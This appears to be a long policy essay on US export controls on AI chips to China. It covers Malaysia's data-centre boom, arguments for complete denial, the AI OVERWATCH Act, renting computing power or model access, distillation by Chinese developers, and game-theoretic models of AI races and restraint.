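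Malaysia has the most to lose. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes a property consultant in Johor, the main data-centre region, who said investors had become more selective but had not left. Projects that depend on Chinese customers could have trouble raising money. A source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian project thought up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built. That is one person's guess, but it supports the view that Chinese demand accounted for much of the boom.

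Malaysia's government cooperated on enforcement but did not accept every American claim. After Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on 24 November, the trade ministry told data-centre operators not to host or serve them. But trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips illegally and that it could not "simply accuse" anyone, Reuters reported, citing the state news agency Bernama.

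On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Washington wanted American companies that make chips in Malaysia to export them only to the United States. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he was prepared to accept this because Malaysia needs investment from companies such as Nvidia and Google. But he would not agree to any condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets.

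The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, but China contributed about 38 billion, and Anwar wants to keep both. Malaysia has neither defected, as Nvidia and Microsoft warned, nor aligned itself with the United States, as the diffusion rule's supporters hoped. Washington can use licences to decide whether a Chinese-owned data centre in Johor gets Nvidia's chips, but it cannot stop the owner from filling it with Huawei's if Huawei has enough to spare.

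## The case for shutting rivals out completely

Huawei has few chips to spare for customers abroad because Chinese companies want more than it can make. Supporters of outright denial see that shortage as the main limit on Chinese AI and want it to last. They think selling China even some chips gives away part of the American lead without getting any restraint from China in return.

### From a fixed lead to the largest possible one

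In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022), who was President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale" under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies. He said this no longer suited the strategic environment and that the country now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. BIS's first controls on AI chips for China took effect the following month.

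Under the sliding scale, each new generation of American chips made an older one safe to sell, so China's chips improved while the gap stayed about the same. Sullivan's doctrine rejects the idea that a chip becomes safe to sell just because Nvidia has a better one. The controls never fully matched the doctrine, since Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China. President Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200, one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, came close to restoring the sliding scale.

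### Why sell nothing

The argument begins with how few AI chips China makes. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ widely. A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cites a Commerce Department projection of at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) gives 805,000, and CSIS had expected 1.8 million. Even the highest figure is about an eighth of the roughly 14 million AI chips American companies were deploying that year. Huawei's chips are also worse, and by its own plans it will have nothing to match the H200 until the end of 2027 at the earliest.

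Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, calls this shortage the central bottleneck keeping China from overtaking the United States. In testimony to Congress, he quoted Chinese scientists who seemed to agree. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, reports that Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of a lack of computing power.

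If chips are the bottleneck, every chip sold eases it. The January 2026 rule capped sales of each chip to China at half of that chip's American sales. Khawam estimates that this allowed nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. If Chinese companies had bought the full amount, they would have had roughly three times as many new chips as from domestic production alone.

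Supporters of denial also doubt that conditions on a sale would hold. Exporters had to certify that their Chinese customers would keep the chips from the military, but Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS pointed out that a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations concluded that no policy of selling AI chips to China could be permissive, enforceable and safe at once, and that Washington should ban all such sales.

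The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that focuses on national security, adds that concessions grow over time. The Trump administration banned sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July and approved sales of the H200 in December, just as federal prosecutors were charging a Houston-based ring with smuggling H200s to China. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) calls the H20 offer a mistake and the H200 offer a worse one, because it rates the H200 as nearly six times as powerful. Under a complete ban, companies would have no performance threshold to lobby over.

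The last step in the argument is that China will build its own chip industry no matter which foreign chips it can buy. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said in January 2026 that importing Nvidia chips would not weaken China's determination to innovate independently. "The purpose of importing is to catch up better," he told state media. If he is right, American chips would help China until its own are good enough, and the United States would have given up its lead without gaining anything in return.

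The least certain step in this argument is the claim that Beijing would keep up its own chip effort even if Chinese companies could get American chips. A trade official has good reason to sound determined, and a government can keep its goal while spending less on it. The question was also unsettled in Congress, where the first draft of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would have ordered the director of national intelligence to determine whether access to American chips would lead Beijing to stop or reduce that effort.

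Some supporters of denial also have a commercial interest in it, because American AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that would buy the chips. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of those developers, compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

A policy of shutting out China can still let other countries buy chips. In its comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security on the diffusion rule, FDD asked for tighter controls where chips might reach China and easier purchases for allies and partners. It would have given priority to countries that screen foreign investment, align their export controls with Washington's, protect their research from spies and treat American AI companies fairly. Like the diffusion rule, this approach would deny chips to China and vary access for third countries.

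### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 18 December 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 decision. The bill's main mechanism is modelled on the one used for arms sales. Before approving a licence for China or another listed adversary, the Commerce Department would have to send the application to Congress and wait 30 days, during which Congress could block the sale by a joint resolution. Commerce would also have to certify that the chips would not help the buyer's military, leave American customers short or reduce the American advantage in total installed computing power.

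The draft covered any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and weaker chips if their performance density was high enough. It also covered chips that move data in and out of memory very quickly, whatever their TPP. This could include a chip like the H20.

On 21 January 2026 Mast's committee approved a tougher version by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. Commerce would have to refuse every application for chips more powerful than the H200, including Nvidia's best Blackwell chips. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) describes this as a two-year ban. To stop Nvidia from designing another chip just under the limit for a ban, Commerce would also have to refuse any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that met the bill's lower performance thresholds. Existing chips such as the H200 would go through the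 30-day review.

That review is weaker than it sounds. The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to stop a sale he wanted. Khawam notes that members have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales since the 1970s, and none has blocked one. Congress has more influence earlier, when the State Department informally consults senior committee members and usually holds back a sale they object to. It is unclear whether Commerce would do the same for chips.

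In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks got his version of the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's annual defence bill. The act would ban the most advanced chips for 18 months and require certifications before Commerce could license less advanced ones, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

Support grew in November, when Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. House Speaker Mike Johnson saw "a developing consensus" for limiting chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions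 needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the act to the final defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the terms as an 18-month ban on Blackwell-class chips, the 30-day review for other advanced chips, and new provisions against Chinese companies using advanced chips remotely in data centres abroad. Congress had not yet voted on the package.

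Even if the act passes, it will fall short of the complete ban that McGuire wants. It would deny China the best chips but allow H200 sales under license, so access would still depend on a chip's performance. Few H200s may be sold this way, because Nvidia has stopped selling them to China under license, although it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

### Moolenaar's rolling threshold

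John Moolenaar co-sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act and is among the strongest critics of chip sales to China. But in August 2025, as chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, he sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a plan for continuing some of those sales. He accepted that selling chips can keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. He objected to Lutnick's approach of selling China the fourth-best American chip, because it ties the limit to American progress, so every advance by Nvidia would improve what China could buy.

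Moolenaar proposed a "rolling technical threshold" that would let American companies sell China only chips marginally better than the best it could make in commercial quantities. BIS would set the limit from a yearly intelligence assessment, using four measures: TPP, performance density, the speed of connections between chips, and memory bandwidth. The same threshold would apply to chips that Chinese customers rented from American cloud companies. The cloud companies would verify those customers' identities, log those customers' work, and refuse military users and anyone trying to train a frontier model.

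He also wanted to limit China's total computing power to 10 percent of America's, to prevent "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". The limit would cover both imported chips and those made in China, so each chip Huawei made would reduce how much Nvidia could sell there.

How much room there would be depends heavily on the intelligence assessment. As a rough example, treat the 14 million American chips of 2025 as H100s and each Huawei chip as 60 percent of one, the figure that DeepSeek's researchers gave for the 910C. China's limit would be 1.4 million H100s. If Huawei made 200,000 chips, as Commerce projected, China could import almost 1.3 million H100s' worth. If it made 1.8 million, as CSIS projected, there would be room for only about 300,000. (A real calculation would cover everything already installed, not one year's additions.)

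Moolenaar's plan would grade China's access to chips by performance, quantity and form. It is much stricter than the January 2026 rule, but it rests on the same belief that a rival with some American chips is easier to manage than one with none. Its terms would not reward restraint, because China would qualify for better American chips by making better ones itself. Once Chinese production reached 10 percent of the American total, imports would have to stop, and Washington could no longer use chip sales to influence Beijing. The plan could still slow Huawei commercially, because Nvidia could always offer Chinese customers something slightly better.

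### Whether denial slows Chinese AI

Denial is pointless if Chinese companies can do as well without the chips. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that they more or less could. The researchers called hardware controls futile because Chinese companies were still getting restricted chips and better software was making weaker chips good enough.

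Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, which the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent trained it on H20s, which were legal to sell to China, and it matched or beat leading open models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 on several tests. Tencent got more out of the chips partly by using a mixture of experts, a design in which the model uses only some of its weights on each piece of text. It also used numbers with fewer bits, which take less memory and time to process, and split the model efficiently across many chips. The H20's memory also helped, since it has more than the usual version of the H100.

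The Tencent example does not show that denial is futile, because Tencent used Nvidia chips. Supporters of denial can answer that Washington should never have allowed the H20. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese developers trained 100 of their 103 models on American hardware in 2024. According to press reports that Moolenaar cites, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips in 2025 but failed because of persistent technical problems. Better software also helps whoever has more chips, since an American company can use Tencent's methods on a cluster many times larger.

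The evidence from 2026 also counts against the claim that software can make up for the shortage. One of the Chinese scientists Pottinger quoted thought the gap with the United States "might even be widening". Pottinger favours strict controls and chose his quotations accordingly, and Chinese scientists might stress the shortage in the hope of getting more chips. The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence. In November, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad before Washington could stop them, which would make little sense if they had enough computing power at home. Beijing has also contributed to the shortage, though, by holding back imports.

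The evidence better supports what *Whack-a-Chip* said about leaks. AI Frontiers cites reports that smugglers brought tens to hundreds of thousands of American AI chips into China in 2024, and Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smuggling continues. That is a lot compared with Huawei's output, though a small share of the American total. The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI without stopping it. Nobody can measure by how much, because there is no China without controls to compare with.

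Slowing China's progress does not necessarily make it race less. FDD itself describes China's AI sector as "weakened but undeterred". Chinese companies have made up for the missing chips by running more of the weaker ones for longer, which uses more electricity, and the armed forces have kept adding AI to their weapons. Banks says the winner of the AI race will determine "the future of global military superiority". A Chinese official who believed that would want to spend more if China fell behind.

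### Nothing left to lose

Complete denial also means the United States can no longer threaten to withhold chips, so it would need another threat to influence China. If Chinese companies were expecting 100,000 American chips next year, Washington could threaten to cancel them unless China called off a dangerous training run. David Sacks made a related argument for the Trump administration, that Chinese AI running on American chips gives the United States leverage.

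Supporters of denial can reply that this leverage is small. Cancelling an order does not recover chips already delivered, and Beijing has discouraged its companies from relying on American supply. A country under a full ban may also gain from its removal, so Washington could offer to lift the ban in return for limits it could verify. But a policy of keeping the largest possible lead makes that offer hard to justify, because any sale would shorten the lead. The AI OVERWATCH Act contains no such offer. Under the committee's version, Commerce could not license any covered chips for China until 14 days after the administration had given Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy".

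China would still have other things to lose even under a complete ban on AI chips. It depends on foreign machines to make its own chips, and the Dutch company ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The MATCH Act, which is due to go into the same defence bill, would restrict sales and servicing of such machines. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it to require American permission instead. Chip factories need regular maintenance, so Washington could grant that permission and later withdraw it.

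## The case for offering rented computing power or model access instead of chips

Some analysts want the United States to offer something it can stop supplying, because it can't take chips back once they are sold and has no sale to cancel if it bans them. This proposal covers three different offers that commentators often treat as one. A cloud company could rent out computing power. A developer could let foreign customers use its finished models over the internet. Or a government could offer either of these, or money, if the recipient promises to limit its own AI development, which the first two offers don't require.

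### Renting chips to Chinese companies

In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Days later, RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) argued that this arrangement gave up leverage. It proposed instead that American cloud companies buy the chips and rent their computing power to Chinese customers.

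The cloud companies would check who their customers were and look for links to the Chinese military, and they could end the service at any time. Chip owners replace their hardware only every three or four years, while rental contracts come up for renewal more often, and RAND counts each renewal as a chance to negotiate. American companies would also earn money both from selling the chips and from renting them out.

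One objection to renting out chips is that customers can use them to train rival models and keep those models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import chips.

How much a customer can train depends on how many chips it rents. Since November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send chips to a data centre abroad that rents Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. That is far too little to train a leading model today, but in practice it could probably train R1, the DeepSeek model that shook stock markets in early 2025, within half a year. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites an estimate that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which 760 H100s could perform in two months at peak speed.

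Epoch AI also finds that AI companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu, spend most of their computing power on experiments rather than final training runs. A limit that rules out one huge training run would still let a Chinese company test many ideas on rented chips before using its own for the final run.

Supporters of renting can reply that a rental contract can set limits that a seller could not enforce. The diffusion rule would have barred validated data centres from renting out chips for frontier training to companies outside the top tier. A stricter contract could allow customers only to run existing models. The cloud company would then have to distinguish training from running models, and a customer who wanted to train would have a reason to disguise it.

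Supporters of this approach can also point out that Chinese companies were already renting chips in countries such as Malaysia, often from non-American operators. If those customers moved to American cloud companies, the US government could monitor them more closely and cut them off more easily.

Even so, the US government may have less legal power over renting from data centres in the United States than over renting from those abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security aimed its November rule at data centres in third countries, and a chip that stays in the United States has not been exported. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, is meant to bring some foreign use of American data centres under export controls. The House had passed a revised version by May. However, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that industry groups and foreign governments were resisting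 the bill, and that questions remained about what treating a cloud service as an export would mean.

### Letting Chinese customers use American models

Using the best American models could bring Chinese companies large economic benefits, and it could both help and hurt China in the AI race. China is short of computing power, and running queries in American data centres would free chips that Chinese companies could use for training. But Chinese developers would also lose customers and revenue at home to American competitors. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in September 2025 that the absence of ChatGPT and other OpenAI products from China had spurred the growth of Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu.

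China's armed forces would probably gain little directly from access to American models, since they would have to send their questions to an American company and they already have Chinese models. According to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on a DeepSeek model. The indirect risk is harder to rule out, because a civilian company could use an American model to build software and then sell it to the military.

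American developers do not currently offer model access to China. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude there, citing national security in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. In September 2025, its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the ban to any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or another unsupported region, wherever it operates. A Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, cannot be a customer. RTÉ noted that some people in China still use ChatGPT and Claude by disguising their location.

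Besides the lost revenue, refusing access may also encourage theft. In testimony to a congressional advisory commission, Lohn (2026) argued that China has more reason to steal a model that it cannot try out. His example was Anthropic's Mythos, which was not open to the public and whose skill at hacking had alarmed security experts. China cannot simply open an account to learn what such a model can do. Access to a public version might satisfy some of that curiosity, but a government that wanted to run the model in secret or without safeguards would still need the weights.

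### Access as one side of a bargain

The most common bargain is aimed at countries that are not leading the race. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible offers by what the recipient would get: inputs such as computing power and data, access to finished AI systems, or money, such as a share of AI companies' profits. Many supporters of benefit sharing want to help low- and middle-income countries develop, and ask for little or nothing in return. But a leading state could tie the benefits to compliance with safety protocols, so that a country that accepted international limits on dangerous AI would get better access than one that refused.

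Dennis and colleagues count China, along with the United States, as a leading AI state, so in their scheme China would more naturally share benefits than receive them. They list less racing as a possible good effect of sharing, because the benefits could persuade a country with modest ambitions to stay out of the race. They also list more dangerous competition as a possible harm, because shared chips or algorithms might create a new competitor.

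Ordinary model access may also be too widely available to trade for promises. By early 2025, people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A government would have to offer something the market did not, such as a lower price, more computing power or an unreleased model. The recipient might then worry that the government would exploit its dependence to pressure it on unrelated matters, which Dennis and colleagues call coercion.

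Washington could make a more selective offer. It could give allies monitored access to unreleased frontier models if they acted at home to stop the spread of AI-enabled weapons. It could offer a competitor such as China narrow models for defending against, for example, cyberattacks or engineered diseases, in exchange for credible commitments to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal model weights. It could also limit what a recipient got by providing a model one to three generations old, a version that refused dangerous questions, or a slow service that ran only a few copies at a time.

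Such limits make the offer safer but less valuable. If Washington wanted China to give up a large part of its AI programme, access to a slow, older model would hardly be enough. Washington might have to share real power, such as a say in how both countries developed and used their most advanced systems.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a bargain on that scale. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would regulate new training runs by size:

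- above 10^24 operations, training would be banned
- between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, it would need approval and monitoring
- below 10^22 operations, it would need neither

The coalition would also restrict research towards superintelligence. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. A private cluster of 16 H100s running at peak 16-bit speed could pass the approval threshold of 10^22 operations in about a week, but would take two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24.

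People could keep using existing AI. DeepSeek could still run R1, for example, but nobody could train a new model with as many operations, because R1's training used about four times the limit. Countries that joined and accepted the limits could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, whether or not they were American allies. Those that stayed out would face export controls on chips and on the machines for making them.

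For China, the main attraction of the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would be that the United States stopped too. They acknowledge that it would cede the American lead in AI and that neither government has the political will for it today. A rental contract includes no comparable American restraint, so a Chinese company that rents H100s from Amazon still has to worry about what OpenAI is training.

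### What each offer gives a rival

A bargain can include almost any benefit, so the table uses the draft by Scher and colleagues as its example.

| | Renting chips | Using a finished model | The draft US–China agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training capacity | Large, unless the contract limits it | None directly | No new training above 10^24 operations |
| Economic benefit | Customers can run their own models and sell services | Customers get the best American tools, and the developer gets the fees | Existing uses continue, but more capable general models do not arrive |
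| Military use | Possible if a customer hides who it works for | The developer can monitor and refuse requests | The main limits fall on training and research, whoever the user is |
| Help with building better models | Room for experiments | Answers that can serve as training data | Research towards superintelligence is banned |

Commercial rental gives Chinese developers what they most lack, which is computing power. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Model access looks much safer than rental because it gives the user neither chips nor weights, though a model's answers can still help someone build another model.

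### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. The developer gives the stronger model many tasks and trains the weaker one to imitate its answers. Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions. According to *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026), all the major developers now forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train a competing model.

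American security agencies say that Chinese companies distill American models regardless. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It describes distillation as the core of their development strategy and says it significantly cuts the time and money they need to train a frontier model.

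The evidence is stronger for some of these companies than for others. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax and over 3.4 million to Moonshot, which leaves very few for DeepSeek. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expected the effect on DeepSeek's next model to be negligible.

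CNAS cites Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek used an estimated 6.4 billion tokens in the stage of R1's training that taught it to imitate good answers. CNAS says the total would exceed this by orders of magnitude even if divided among the three companies, but an equal split gives each company about 8 to 21 times as much.

To estimate what such data is worth, Epoch AI looked at models that developers had openly distilled. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen trained on R1's answers improved greatly on mathematics and science tests, but smaller versions retained less of R1's ability. On one set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored about 80 percent, a 32-billion-weight version about 73 percent, and a 1.5-billion-weight version 29 percent. Based on a broader range of tests, Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation can cut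 the computing power a developer needs by a factor of several, but probably not ten. If the factor were three, a tenfold American advantage in computing power would in effect shrink to a little over threefold.

Distillation may also matter less now that developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeds. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, describes distilled data as mostly a cheap way to get started, with the large gains in capability coming from reinforcement learning. Beren works at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), this is because a model trained by reinforcement learning has practised recovering from its own mistakes. A model that only imitates good answers has not, so its errors build up over a long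 task, and it can score nearly as well on a benchmark but still be a poor agent for a week's work.

Nobody has directly measured the effect of distillation on a leading Chinese model. CNAS explains that this would require training the model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Its best argument is indirect, that companies in a fiercely competitive market would not put this much effort into distillation if it did not benefit them. That is a convincing argument that distillation is useful to these companies, but the benefit could simply be that it is cheaper than hiring experts to write training data.

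An official offer of model access to China would not create the distillation problem, since the companies that Anthropic accused were already using Claude without permission. The offer might make the problem worse by giving distillers more legitimate traffic to hide in. It might also reduce the problem if developers dealt directly with identified Chinese banks and manufacturers and continued to refuse Chinese AI companies. CNAS notes that a developer can see far more about a customer on its own service than about one who comes through a cloud company or another intermediary.

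Developers can also make their models harder to copy. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence of a drop of about 90 to 99 percent in the data that distillers collected. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, which is more useful for training than its final answers. If the reduction lasts, it removes much of the objection to model access. But distillers have adapted before. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

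Washington has been moving towards tighter control. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, interpreted the memorandum as an attempt to keep access to frontier AI aligned with American interests. A Chinese official who shared that view would be wary of relying on any American offer of access.

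### What Chinese open-weight models do to the offer

An offer of model access is valuable because the best American models are ahead of the alternatives, but that lead is a matter of months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI put open-weight models from any country an average of four months behind the best closed models, a difference in ability about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

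Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer still on some tests in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that K3 ranked third on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat GPT-5.6-Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. These scores may overstate K3's ability if Moonshot trained it on American models' outputs, which the company has neither confirmed nor denied.

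A simple formula helps show how quickly an offer of access to one particular model loses value. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, studied when developers should publish a model's weights and assumed that people who cannot get a model eventually find a substitute, with a constant chance of doing so at any moment. The chance that someone still has no substitute after a given time is then:

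e^(−time ÷ average wait)

If China takes an average of seven months to match a new American model, the chance that it still has no equivalent after a year is about 18 percent. If the average is four months, the chance is about 5 percent. By this estimate, a promise of access to today's best American model would be worth little to China by next year, while a promise of access to every new model on its release day would be worth much more because it would keep Chinese users several months ahead of what they could get at home.

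Suppliers have a narrow range of useful models to offer. The newest models are worth trading for, but suppliers also have the most reason to protect them. A supplier worried about military use or distillation might prefer to offer an older model, but one that is more than a few months old may be no better than a free Chinese alternative.

Commey adds that withholding a model mainly delays people who have no other way to get similar abilities. A well-funded Chinese AI company can distil an American model, buy access through an intermediary or train its own, but a small business in a poorer country has fewer choices. Kimi K3 is free to download, but at one byte for each of its 2.8 trillion weights, holding it in memory would take 35 H100s, which would cost about $1.1 million at the 2025 price. The business could still pay Moonshot or another provider to run K3, so an American developer would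 compete with a Chinese service even where nobody owned a suitable chip.

China needs less American help to run its models than to train them. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek optimised V4 to run on Huawei's chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction. American officials say DeepSeek trained the model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwells. A subscription to an American model would be a convenience for such a company, but a few thousand rented Blackwells could replace the smuggled ones.

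## Whether shared access can persuade a rival not to race

An offer of rented chips or model access affects a rival's decision to race only if it changes the difference between what the rival would get from racing and what it would get from holding back. A generous offer can easily leave that difference unchanged, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a rival has a 20 percent chance of winning a race for advanced AI. The prize is worth 100 to it, and racing costs 10. On average, racing is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Holding back is worth nothing, so under outright denial the rival races. Other offers give these results:

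| What the supplier offers | Value of racing | Value of holding back | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (outright denial) | 10 | 0 | Race |
| Access worth 12, whatever the rival does | 22 | 12 | Race |
| Access worth 12, only if it holds back | 10 | 12 | Hold back |
| The same, with a 25 percent chance of losing the access anyway | 10 | 9 | Race |
| Chips that raise its chance of winning to 30 percent | 20 | 0 | Race |

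Unconditional access makes the rival richer, but the rival still gains 10 by racing. Making access conditional on not racing gives it a slightly better reason to hold back, at 12 against 10. If the rival expects to lose access anyway with probability p, when it is too late to race, holding back is worth 12 × (1 − p), which is less than 10 once p is more than one in six.

In this example, giving a rival chips without conditions makes restraint harder to secure because it doubles the value of racing. To persuade a rival that already had the chips not to race, a supplier would need to offer something worth more than 20. The table leaves out any commercial use of the chips.

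The January 2026 rule on American chip sales to China did not require China to train fewer or smaller models. A rental contract of the kind RAND proposes could include that condition.

A deal could also benefit both sides. Suppose the leader has the other 80 percent chance of winning and also values the prize at 100. If the rival drops out, the leader gains 20, while the rival needs only a little over 10 to agree. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a treaty under which both sides hold back, and finds that even a state with an 80 percent chance of winning could gain by joining if a race carries a high enough risk of catastrophe. So the difficulty is often whether each side can believe the other's promise.

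### Making defeat less costly

Even unconditional access can weaken a rival's incentive to race if it is useful only to the loser. Dennis and colleagues argue that a credible promise to share the benefits of AI would make losing seem less damaging. In the example, suppose the leader promises the rival access worth 12 if the rival loses, whether or not it raced. Racing is now worth 19.6 to the rival and holding back is worth 12, so the advantage of racing shrinks from 10 to 7.6. Holding back would become the better choice only if the promised access were worth more than 50, or half the prize.

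*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A race carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that harms both. The less the winner gains over the loser, the less severe the catastrophe has to be for a mutual pause to be stable. But a race is hardest to avoid when the two states are nearly level, so chips that help the trailing state catch up could undo the benefit of a promise to share the winnings.

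*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives another reason to worry about a laggard catching up. In its model, a laggard that is not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

Offering money or model access may also fail to address a rival's greatest fear, which is what the winner could do to it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats this as a signalling problem, in which a state that expects a decisive advantage tries to convince its rival that it will respect the rival's sovereignty. If it fails, the rival may attack before the state gains that advantage. China could value access to American models highly and still not accept it as compensation for the risk to its sovereignty.

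### Stafford and Trager's model

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, is the most direct analysis of trading access for restraint. It is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. The paper models two states, a leader and a laggard, each with a stock of AI knowledge.

In every round, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a new unit of knowledge but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each new unit of knowledge has some chance of producing transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic balance. Neither state knows in advance how much knowledge that will take. In every round after the breakthrough, the state that reached it first gains and the other loses.

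Knowledge also brings benefits before then. The two states split the benefits of what they both know, while the leader keeps all the benefits of what only it knows.

The leader can give away some of its knowledge, for instance by training foreign scientists or relaxing export controls on technology. Under the deal that Stafford and Trager study, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older unit of knowledge, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, cooperation ends for good.

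Both states can end up better off. The laggard gains knowledge at no cost, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. There are also fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments and it shares only what it has tested.

### Why the gap matters

If everyday advances in AI bring little benefit, a large enough gap between the leader and the laggard prevents a race, because a laggard with almost no chance of winning gives up with or without a deal.

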